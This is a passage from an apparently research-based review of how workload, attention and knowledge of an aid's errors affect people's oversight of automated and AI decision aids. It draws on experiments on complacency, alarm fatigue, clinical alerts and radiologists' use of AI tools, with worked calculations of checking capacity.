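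After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

The other tasks mattered, but they can't have used up all of people's attention, because participants with changing automation also had to steer and manage fuel, and they still caught many more failures. People with several jobs seem to stop watching a system once its behaviour becomes predictable, even if they could spare the attention. The experiment varied how reliable the automation was but not what people had learned about when it failed, so it cannot show whether such knowledge would have kept them watching.

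Parasuraman and Manzey developed this idea in a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). On their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one, and people move their attention to the work that won't get done without them. Experts do this as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. They attribute automation bias, in which people let automated advice replace their own search for information, to similar shifts of attention, and conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Experiments by Manzey's group, from before and after the review, suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for one kind of training.

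### What eye movements show

If complacency is a matter of attention, it should show in where people look. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) tracked the eye movements of 65 engineering students in a newer version of the same flight simulation. The students kept a drifting cursor on target with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and watched four engine gauges. Each of the three ten-minute blocks had sixteen engine faults, which disappeared after ten seconds if nobody dealt with them.

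Four groups had a red warning light that signalled faults. It never gave a false alarm, but it missed five, four, two or one of the 16 faults in each block, depending on the group. The experimenters told these students that the light was not perfectly reliable, but not how often it failed or which faults it would miss. A fifth group had no warning light.

*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), an earlier report on the experiment, also reports how many of the light's misses people caught on their own. In the table, a higher steering error means the cursor was further from its target.

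| Faults the light signalled | Students' estimate of its reliability | Unsignalled faults they caught | All faults caught, by person and light together | Steering error, first block | Steering error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No light | – | – | 73.2% | 131.8 | 124.6 |
| 68.75% | 66.8% | 74.9% | 90.7% | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 72.4% | 70.5% | 92.5% | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 80.1% | 57.7% | 93.3% | 144.6 | 127.6 |
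| 93.75% | 87.1% | 51.3% | 95.8% | 137.8 | 129.6 |

Students with the two most reliable lights spent the least time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable light looked at them more and more as the experiment went on, much like the students who had no light. This group took the time from steering, and was the only one whose steering got worse. The differences arose while the light was off, when it might have been missing something.

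People can adjust their attention to an aid's reliability while doing two other tasks, though this has a drawback. Onnasch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which estimated that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. In Onnasch and colleagues' own experiment, even the least reliable warning light helped people detect faults. But those people had to watch the gauges about as much as people without a light, so it saved them little attention.

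The students with the best light caught only about half of the faults it missed, which looks like complacency. However, the differences between groups on this measure were not statistically significant, partly because the better lights missed so few faults. Poor error knowledge cannot explain the low catch rate, because these students thought the light was less reliable than it was and so, if anything, should have watched the gauges too closely.

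A rough calculation suggests that looking less was reasonable. Suppose a person glances at the gauges at random moments, g times a minute. A fault lasts ten seconds, or a sixth of a minute, so the chance of catching it is

P(catch) = 1 − e^(−g/6)

Catching 51% of unsignalled faults takes about four glances a minute, and catching 75% takes about eight, or 40 more over ten minutes. The best light missed one fault in that time, so the extra glances would catch about a quarter of a fault, or one more fault for every 170 extra glances. The weakest light missed five, so they would catch one more for every 34. All these glances take attention away from the steering and fuel tasks.

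The same checking rule applies here, except that checking takes attention instead of time. The students knew roughly how often the light failed but not when, so they could only check the gauges more or less often overall. Someone who knew the failure region, for example that the light missed faults mainly in one engine, could have watched that engine's gauge and mostly ignored the other three.

This calculation doesn't excuse everyone who looks away, however, because in a cockpit a single missed failure can outweigh a great deal of accurate steering. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) with automation that was right 87%, 98% or 99.7% of the time. The more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures participants noticed and the more slowly they responded to them. This did not change over three sessions of about 100 minutes each.

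### Meeting failures in training

In the monitoring experiments, people could discover the automation's failures only by watching for them. Researchers in Berlin tried giving people some knowledge of errors in advance, in a task that was demanding throughout. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and, in most versions, recommended how to deal with it. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for only ten seconds. As side tasks, they also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

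Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared being told about failures with experiencing them. They warned all 23 participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail and they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group. For the other, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter gave feedback on which faults participants had detected.

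In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent on the tenth. This fault was missed by 80% of participants who had only heard the warning, compared with 18% of those who had met silent failures in training. The trained group had also been inspecting the system more in quiet periods, making 19 clicks a minute compared with the warned group's 14. By the next silent failure, three faults later, the warned group had caught up, and only 22% missed it.

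For the final fault, the alarm worked but the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. The training made no difference. Participants had learned that the alarm could stay silent, but they did not apply that lesson to the diagnoses, and both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same group that used the opposite training and found the opposite result. Participants who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not inspect the system more while the alarm was quiet.

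Together, these results show busy people using error knowledge almost as well as one could hope. They applied what they had learned to the part of the system that had failed and kept relying on the rest. But training on one weakness does not protect people against another. Both experiments had only about a dozen people in each group. Neither had a low-load condition, so they show that error knowledge can help during a demanding task but not how much the side tasks reduced its benefit. The trained group had also learned more than the warned group, since they knew that failures did happen and roughly how often.

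A larger experiment supports the value of experience with an aid's errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students used the same simulation after an explicit warning to check the aid's diagnoses. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start, and gave all of them a wrong one at the end, after five or 20 correct ones. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the last wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

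After the early failure in this experiment, participants' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They continued to look at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% in the group that had not seen a failure. One bad experience seems to have set a habit that lasted at least two hours, but a laboratory session cannot show whether it would last through months of good advice.

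### Checking without taking anything in

People don't always benefit from a check they carry out. In another experiment in the same paper, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 students worked without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Although the experimenters had warned everyone to check, 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis, with rates between 36% and 50% in each group. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

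Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened all the readings they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Students who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven people had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped part of the check. Of the five who had looked at everything, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and that person could give no clear reason.

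Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". It is a problem for anyone who judges oversight by whether people carry out their checks. A hospital could confirm from its computer records that the radiologist opened the older scan, but the radiologist could still have missed what was on it. In the checking rule, inattention lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error, and can reduce it to almost zero with no visible change in behaviour.

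The side tasks may have contributed to this, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because everyone had them. Almost all the students who worked alone got the diagnosis right, even though they had the same side tasks and more to do.

### Remembering a weakness at the right moment

Even an attentive person has to remember the AI's weakness in time to use that knowledge. The radiologist's intention, perhaps formed weeks ago in a training session, is something like "if the patient was lying down, look again for a small collapse". To act on it, the radiologist has to notice the patient's position, and that has to remind them of the intention.

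The Berlin simulation offers some indirect evidence that a heavy workload interferes with this sort of remembering. In one side task, an icon on the screen prompted participants to click. In the other, they had to remember to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds without a prompt. Manzey and colleagues scored both tasks only while participants were dealing with a fault. When the most capable version of the aid took over much of that work, participants immediately became better at recording the level on time. Those with less capable versions improved more slowly, and those without an aid hardly improved at all. Reaction times to the icon did not change detectably.

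Reducing the workload therefore helped with the task that depended on memory but not with the one that had a prompt. This is what we would expect if busy people first forget the things they intend to do without a prompt. Some of Boussemart and colleagues' missile planners described the same kind of lapse. But a task that recurs every minute is very different from a weakness that matters once in 20 cases. Rare cases should be harder, because the intention has longer to fade between them.

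### Why complicated rules are harder to use

Some weaknesses are easier to keep in mind than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how the shape of an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong, affects the people who work with it. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), writes a user's beliefs about this boundary as a function

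m: x → {T, F}

which assigns each case x either to T, where the user trusts the AI to be right, or to F, where the user doesn't. An ideal user's function would match the AI's real boundary exactly. Real users have to piece theirs together from a limited number of cases, with a limited memory.

Bansal and colleagues had participants judge simple objects with an AI's help and work out from feedback where the AI failed. They varied how simply the boundary around the AI's errors could be described (parsimony). For example, "wrong on squares" is simpler than "wrong on blue squares". They also varied whether the AI always failed inside the boundary or only some of the time (stochasticity), and how many features each object had, since every feature is another possible explanation for an error. People and AI did better together when the boundary was simple and consistent and the objects had few features.

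The experiment shows that complicated boundaries are harder to learn and use, but the participants had no second task, so it didn't test whether load adds to the difficulty. There is good reason to expect that it does. Suppose a weakness applies only when several conditions hold at once, and the user has to notice each one separately. If the chance of noticing any one condition is p, the chance of recognising a case that meets all k conditions is p^k. The table uses invented values of p, 95% for a user with attention to spare and 80% for a user with a second task.

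| Conditions in the rule | Recognises the case, attention to spare | Recognises the case, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 51% |

With the second task, this user loses 15 percentage points when the rule has one condition and 35 when it has three. The real loss could be smaller, because conditions often occur together, or because an expert may see "small collapse in a patient lying down" as a single familiar pattern. According to the dual-process accounts described earlier, practice should produce this kind of recognition.

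A busy user may also remember only part of a rule. If a rule has three independent conditions and each holds in half of all cases, the full rule picks out one case in eight. A user who forgets one condition will distrust the AI in one case in four. Half of the resulting checks will be wasted, and a user who rejects the AI's advice without checking will throw away good advice in the extra cases. Forgetting part of a rule can therefore cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

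An inconsistent boundary causes a different problem. If an AI fails on only 30% of the cases that fit the rule, a user who remembers the weakness and checks will usually find that the AI was right, and will gradually learn that remembering is not worth the effort. Most real failure regions are inconsistent in this way, including the radiologist's.

An experiment could test whether busy people forget a failure region they have learned about. Half of them would see a short reminder whenever a case fell inside the region. If the reminder helped them perform as well as people without a second task, the problem was that they had forgotten the region. If it made no difference, the problem would be in how they checked the AI's answer.

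### Overloaded, or not trying hard enough?

The most obvious explanation for these findings is that people have too little attention for all their tasks. Another is that they have enough but give too little of it to the AI. Reducing their workload helps in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

The experiments described so far support the alternative more than one might expect. In the 1993 flight simulation, people with the same three tasks watched the automation closely or hardly at all, depending on whether its reliability changed. The Berlin students with an aid reported a lower workload than those who worked alone, and they were the ones who got the last fault wrong.

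Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera had 120 medical students prescribe medicines in a simulated hospital system whose alerts were correct, incorrect or switched off. The students could look up any medicine in a drug reference, but nobody taught them which alerts would be wrong. Some scenarios were simple and others complex, and the researchers interrupted students during some of the simple ones. When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students missed more errors than they did with alerts switched off. They also acted on false alerts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), the first report of this work, found that neither interruptions nor complex scenarios made this over-reliance on the alerts detectably worse.

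In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2018), Lyell and colleagues found that complex scenarios increased the students' cognitive load. Yet students who missed prescribing errors reported a lower load than those who caught them, and the researchers suggest that such misses come from putting in too little mental effort. A third paper, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), fits this explanation. Students consulted the drug reference less when they had alerts, and those who didn't consult it made more errors.

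The link between low load and errors could run in either direction. Checking a drug reference takes effort, so students who skipped it would have found the task easier, whatever their reason for skipping it. A student who felt overwhelmed and gave up on checking would then report a moderate load and miss the error, and the data would not distinguish that student from one who had never tried to check. The finding that interruptions and complexity made no difference is better evidence because the researchers controlled both, though a brief interruption in a simulation is milder than a night on a busy ward.

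A systematic review of 40 studies by Lyell and Coiera, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically making a diagnosis where the automated answer was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera therefore questioned the prevailing view in human factors that automation bias occurs only when people have several competing tasks. The evidence fit that view better for monitoring tasks, where people can verify the automation by glancing at a gauge.

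That difference helps to reconcile the evidence. People do easy checks, like reading a gauge, well unless something else draws them away, but the difficulty of a hard check is enough to put them off even without a second task. Manzey and colleagues saw a mild version of this among busy participants, who looked at 98% of the necessary information when verifying a diagnosis took two readings, and at 91% when it also took two test interventions in the system. A diagnosis from a chest X-ray is hard to verify, so the radiologist could fall for the tool's wrong answer even without other work or interruptions.

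People hand some work to a computer when their attention is stretched, but rarely all of it. In *Offloading under cognitive load* (2023), Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues asked people to follow several moving targets among identical distractors. Participants first did this alone, and could then pass as many targets as they liked to a computer partner. They passed on some but not all, and followed the ones they kept more accurately than they had alone. In a second experiment, participants still kept some targets even though the researchers had told them in advance that the computer tracked perfectly.

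Participants seem to have given the computer enough work to make the rest manageable. Those who knew it was perfect would have given it everything if they only wanted to save effort, and participants would have kept more for themselves if they distrusted computers. The experiment provides little evidence about how people handle errors, because the computer made none and participants did not have to check it. It does suggest that overloaded people choose which work to hand over, and a person who knows where an AI is weak could choose to hand over the cases where it is strong.

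Neither explanation covers all the results, and the two can reinforce each other. Habits that people form under pressure can persist after the pressure ends, as seems to have happened in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment.

### Estimating an operator's load from the surroundings

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) starts from the case of an overloaded submarine technician, who operates the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. An AI investigates anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review, but it produces these explanations faster than anyone can read them. A sign of a real intrusion may appear in the same list as a notice about old printer software.

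These systems usually use the AI's own confidence to decide what a person should review. Conklin and colleagues object that this treats the reviewer's capacity as constant. The technician is busiest when the submarine is near the surface, surrounded by other vessels and manoeuvring often, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage.

They propose to estimate the technician's load from data the submarine already records, without body sensors. For example, tracking more than 15 vessels or making three or more manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high load. As load rises, the AI would handle more low-risk cases itself and show the technician a single doubtful step instead of a whole chain of reasoning. A separate estimate would track how exposed the submarine is to attack, so that warnings still appear during busy periods when the submarine's communications are open.

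Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested this design on operators, and they describe their central claim, that such measurements predict how well people review the AI's reasoning, as a hypothesis. They also recognise that an AI which takes over more work under load could get the technician into the habit of approving whatever is left. They would therefore have the system record every case it hides and regularly make the technician review some cases in full.

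The number of nearby vessels gives some indication of how much attention the technician has to spare, but it doesn't show whether the technician gives any of it to the AI. On a calm watch the system would treat the technician as able to review long explanations properly, but the evidence on effort suggests that this may be wrong. The Berlin students had a lighter workload with their aid than without it, yet 11 of them opened every reading that contradicted its diagnosis and still accepted the diagnosis.

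## Ignoring or rejecting advice wholesale under load

Suppose the radiologist's AI tool, which misses some collapsed lungs, also raises false alarms, often because it mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung. With enough time, the radiologist can check whether each mark is a skin fold. With a long queue of scans, the radiologist may remember only that the tool is often wrong, which is true, and start ignoring all its marks, including the correct ones.

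The best-studied version of this is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones.

### Why alarms for rare events are mostly false

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm system is the share of its alarms that are real:

PPV = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. An AI tool marks nine of them and also marks 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of its 59 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 15%. In an emergency department where 200 in every 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same tool would raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, a PPV of 82%. A radiologist who worked in both places would have good reason to treat its alarms differently in each.

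Some real systems have a far lower PPV. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of software that sorts warnings of cyberattacks, cites a large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, so an analyst would have to check about 10,000 alerts to find one that mattered.

The tool's all-clears are much more trustworthy than its alarms. In the first setting, it leaves 941 X-rays unmarked, only one of which shows a collapse. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of all-clears that are correct, is therefore 99.9%.

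Ignoring the alarms can even give higher average accuracy than following them. Someone who followed the tool every time would classify 949 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly, while calling every X-ray clear would get 990 right but miss all ten collapsed lungs.

### Matching the odds or following one rule

When people can't check doubtful alarms, some respond in proportion to how often the alarms are real, which psychologists call probability matching. If 30% of alarms are real, they respond to about 30% of all alarms. Others respond to nearly all alarms or nearly none, which is called extreme responding.

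The table compares these strategies for 100 alarms, 30 of them real. The last row assumes that 40 of the 70 false alarms are skin folds, which the radiologist can recognise at a glance, and that no real collapse looks like a skin fold.

| Strategy | Real alarms missed | False alarms acted on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all alarms | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Respond to 30%, chosen at random | 21 | 21 | 58 |
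| Respond to all alarms | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Ignore only the skin folds | 0 | 30 | 70 |

If v is the PPV, matching the odds gives an accuracy of v² + (1 − v)². With a PPV of 30%, that is 0.09 + 0.49 = 58%. Someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones will always do at least as well with one of the extreme rules, which are to respond to every alarm or to ignore every alarm. Responding to every alarm is best if a missed alarm does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wasted response (70 ÷ 30), and ignoring every alarm is best if it does less.

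A radiologist who knows the failure region can instead ignore only the alarms set off by skin folds. This gives as many correct decisions as ignoring every alarm, and no collapse is missed. But it requires looking at every mark, which a busy radiologist may not do.

Security analysts use this kind of selective rule. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), they learn to ignore whole classes of alerts that harmless local activity explains. They risk missing a real attack that looks like that activity.

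### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

The most thorough test of these strategies comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 students. The students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light indicated a faulty container and a green light indicated a good one. The students could send each container for rework or let it pass.

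In all five groups, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were real. Students first judged 100 containers with feedback, then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong. They therefore knew how often it erred, but its errors were random, so they could not learn which containers it would misjudge.

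The table shows the most common response to an alarm in three of the five groups.

| Experiment | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | 10% of alarms real | 50% real | 70% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (56 students) | No check possible | One | Ignore | Respond to some | Respond |
| 2 (80 students) | 8 seconds | One | Check | Check | Check |
| 3 (60 students) | 14 seconds | One | Check | Check | Check |
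| 4 (60 students) | 8 seconds | Two | Ignore | Check | Respond |

In the first experiment, 35 students had alarms that were real half the time or less. Sixteen of them ignored at least 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Those who responded to some tended to respond more often than the alarms were real. When half the alarms were real, for example, they responded to 66%. In an earlier experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), it was much more common for participants to match their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, and only about 10% followed an all-or-none rule.

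Ignoring alarms also freed time for the arithmetic, and the groups with less reliable alarms completed more orders. Distrust of the system may have played little part in the students' decisions to ignore alarms. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) report that the larger the share of alarms students believed to be real, the more often they responded. Their stated trust in the alarms did not explain this link.

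In the second experiment, students could open a display that always showed whether the alarm was real, though they couldn't do the arithmetic while it was open. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, no student ignored 90% of the alarms. That group made 98% of its decisions about alarms correctly, compared with 82% in the group where 70% of alarms were real, because students with better alarms often acted on them without checking them. Checking took time from the arithmetic, and students whose alarms were real half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

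In the third experiment, students had to check two readings instead of one, which took almost twice as long. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern across the groups hardly changed. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms.

In the fourth experiment, the check went back to its original length, but students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. This changed how they responded to the most and least reliable alarms. When 10% of alarms were real, students ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 70% were real, they mostly sent the container for rework without checking. Checking remained the most common response only when 30% or 50% were real.

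The extra task also made students check fewer all-clears (green lights). In the group where 93% of all-clears were correct, students with one other task checked about 40% of them, while students with two checked about 9%. The heavier workload therefore made students check less and go with whatever was usually true, which could mean either rejecting or accepting the system's output. They ignored alarms when most were false and believed all-clears when most were right.

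This was close to what the experiment's scoring favoured. Students gained two points for a correct decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one and earned 1.5 for each chemical order. At the pace of the first experiment, they completed an order about every ten seconds, so an eight-second check took time worth roughly 1.2 points. Compared with ignoring the alarm, a check raised the expected score from the container decision by only 0.4 points if 10% of alarms were real, but by two points if half were. Students in the second experiment were therefore checking too much when alarms were rarely real, and the extra task largely corrected this.

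However, the points treated a missed fault and a needless rework as equally bad, and a missed fault could be far worse in a real plant. Manzey and colleagues also compared the second and fourth experiments, which used separate groups of students, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

The rational-inattention model has a lower threshold, below which people reject advice without checking it, and an upper one, above which they accept it without checking. The model fits the fourth experiment well but the third less well, because a longer check should also have made students ignore the least reliable alarms. Perhaps students were still willing to spend 14 seconds on a check when only one other task was waiting.

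### Knowing about the system and knowing about the alarm

People don't always ignore a system they know makes errors. In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity* (Bliss, Jeans and Prioux, 1996), 100 undergraduates responded to alarms while doing a continuous tracking task. Some learned in advance how reliable the alarm system was, and some received information during the task about each alarm's validity.

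Students who knew the system's reliability beforehand responded to more alarms than those who didn't. Students with information about each alarm responded to fewer, but more appropriately. Knowing the overall reliability can only raise or lower a person's general willingness to respond, whereas information about an individual alarm helps them choose the right ones. Everyone had the tracking task, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of information would have helped more if they had had less to do.

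### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors' computer systems produce large numbers of warnings and reminders, mostly from fixed rules rather than AI. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to them between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

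The table compares how many reminders clinicians accepted when they were above or below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Accepted by clinicians above the median | Accepted by clinicians below it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year | 17.0% | 25.4% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference.

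This is weak evidence that busy clinicians are no more likely to dismiss reminders, because visits per year measure how much someone works, not how rushed they are. A part-time doctor who sees 20 patients in a morning could have a low annual total but little time to read each reminder. The records also contained no information on interruptions, time pressure or what clinicians knew about the alerts' errors.

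Clinicians may have dismissed repeated alerts more easily because they had already dealt with the first one. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later copies for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first one. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Many of these overrides were probably sensible, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together doesn't need to decide again at every prescription. But the same habit would make a doctor miss a warning that had become relevant because the patient's kidneys were failing.

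Clinicians did not seem to tire of reminders just from seeing them for a long time. Ancker and colleagues could follow six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, and patients seen later in the season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere.

In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared while they were opening a patient's record for another purpose. Some reported less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them altogether. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. In some of these studies, staff had disabled or avoided the alarms after earlier experiences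 of exhaustion.

### Radiologists who set the AI aside

Radiologists sometimes dismiss AI results they have deliberately opened. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing and interviewing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the result of an AI tool, which gave no reasons. The tool's results differed from the radiologists' opinions in most cases the researchers observed.

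The breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. One said of a result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it". They knew from years of use that the tool mistakenly marked harmless scars and calcium deposits. One of them thought it detected tiny deposits better than she did, but it marked so many unimportant ones that she and most of her colleagues found the results of little use.

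Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the chest radiologists were also overstretched but still regularly investigated the marks on their CT scans. They zoomed in, changed the contrast, compared older scans and often revised their opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to do this when the AI reduces their uncertainty, when they have more time and when they have richer images to check it against.

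The first of these may matter a lot. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a small nodule, and a mark showed them where to look. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether something they had already seen was cancer, and an unexplained mark helped little with that. The third department estimated children's bone age from a single hand X-ray. Radiologists there who disagreed with the AI could only look at the same image again, and they rarely changed their minds.

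Nobody knows how many of the dismissed marks were correct, because the researchers had no long-term records of the patients' health. The study was also observational and covered only one hospital, whose departments differed in many ways. It shows how experts under pressure set AI results aside, but not how much less often they would do so with more time.

A newer survey found similar doubts about AI that looks for bleeding in the brain. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, questioned 65 radiologists who read scans remotely. Half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it didn't. A third said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. Many attributed the tool's errors to specific causes, such as calcium deposits and blurring from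 movement, so they could describe at least some of the conditions in which it fails.

But people can distrust a result without dismissing it. Almost a third of respondents said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, which suggests they were still paying attention to the alarms. The survey also didn't compare busy shifts with quiet ones.

### What tips a busy person towards acceptance or rejection

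When people stop checking, the errors they have noticed affect what they do instead. A false alarm is obvious to anyone who looks into it, but a missed problem may stay hidden until the patient gets worse. In the earlier example, the radiologist would see about 50 false alarms for every missed collapse, and might never learn of the miss. The radiologist might naturally conclude that the tool's marks are unreliable but its all-clears are safe. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, only 18% of radiologists considered false alarms infrequent enough to be acceptable, while 43% agreed that the tool rarely missed important bleeding.

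A chatbot's wrong answers often look as good as its right ones, so users may not notice enough errors to become suspicious unless they get feedback, as some of Shaw and Nave's participants did.

People under load also tend to choose whatever takes less work. A doctor can close a reminder and carry on, whereas accepting it may mean ordering a test and explaining it to the patient. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, disagreeing with the AI took more work than accepting its figures, and people rejected fewer of them. The breast radiologists had already formed an opinion when they saw the AI's marks, so dismissing a mark took less work than reconsidering, especially with so little time.

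Students in the chemical plant study responded to an alarm with little more than a click, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated how often they acted on alarms without checking them. More students might have ignored the alarm if responding had meant shutting down a production line. In radiology, three of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance* said they would tolerate some false alarms if they could verify them quickly and the AI caught findings that a person might miss.

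Fear of making the more serious error can keep people checking an aid's advice. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, asked 72 students to look for a number in blurry images with an imperfect aid. The researchers told some students that the task was cancer screening and others that it was sorting types of tissue. Students lost two points for taking a second look and ten for a wrong answer. The cancer-screening group took more second looks, especially when the aid was prone to false alarms. Students also rechecked "no target" results more often than "target" results, even when both were equally reliable. The paper doesn't describe teaching students where the aid went wrong. They also had no other task, so this caution might weaken under load. In the chemical plant experiments, it weakened but did not disappear.

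Outside the laboratory, people often worry most about the mistake they could be blamed for. A third of the radiologists in the brain-bleeding survey felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, and one commented that the AI could "frame" them. An ignored mark leaves a record that a lawyer could use if the patient did have a bleed. This gives radiologists a reason to act on marks they don't believe, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. They can do so by consulting a colleague, and some respondents reported that the tool's false alarms led to unnecessary consultations.

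## When there is more AI output than time to check it

A user can know exactly where an AI fails, recognise every doubtful output and want to check it, and still let errors through because there are too many outputs to check. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits office receives 60 AI-written summaries of case files a day and knows that the AI often misreads handwritten notes, which appear in 12 of the files. Comparing a summary with its file takes 6 minutes, and the caseworker has 90 minutes a day for this, enough for 15 checks. Checking the 12 doubtful summaries takes 72 minutes, which leaves time to check three of the other 48.

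The office then takes on more cases, and the AI produces 120 summaries a day. Now 24 come from files with handwritten notes, and checking them all would take 144 minutes. The caseworker can check at most 15 and has to pass the other nine unchecked, even if each would be worth a six-minute check on its own.

In general, a user can check the whole failure region as long as

n × f × t ≤ B

Here n is the number of outputs a day, f is the share in the failure region, t is the time a check takes and B is the time available for checking. The caseworker's limit is 90 ÷ (0.2 × 6) = 75 summaries a day. Above that, the caseworker has to choose which to check among summaries that look equally doubtful.

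The table shows how this affects errors if, as in the earlier example, the AI is wrong in 25% of cases inside the failure region and 3% outside it, and a check catches 80% of errors.

| Summaries per day | Errors the AI makes | Errors missed by a caseworker who knows the failure region | Errors missed by a caseworker who checks 15 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

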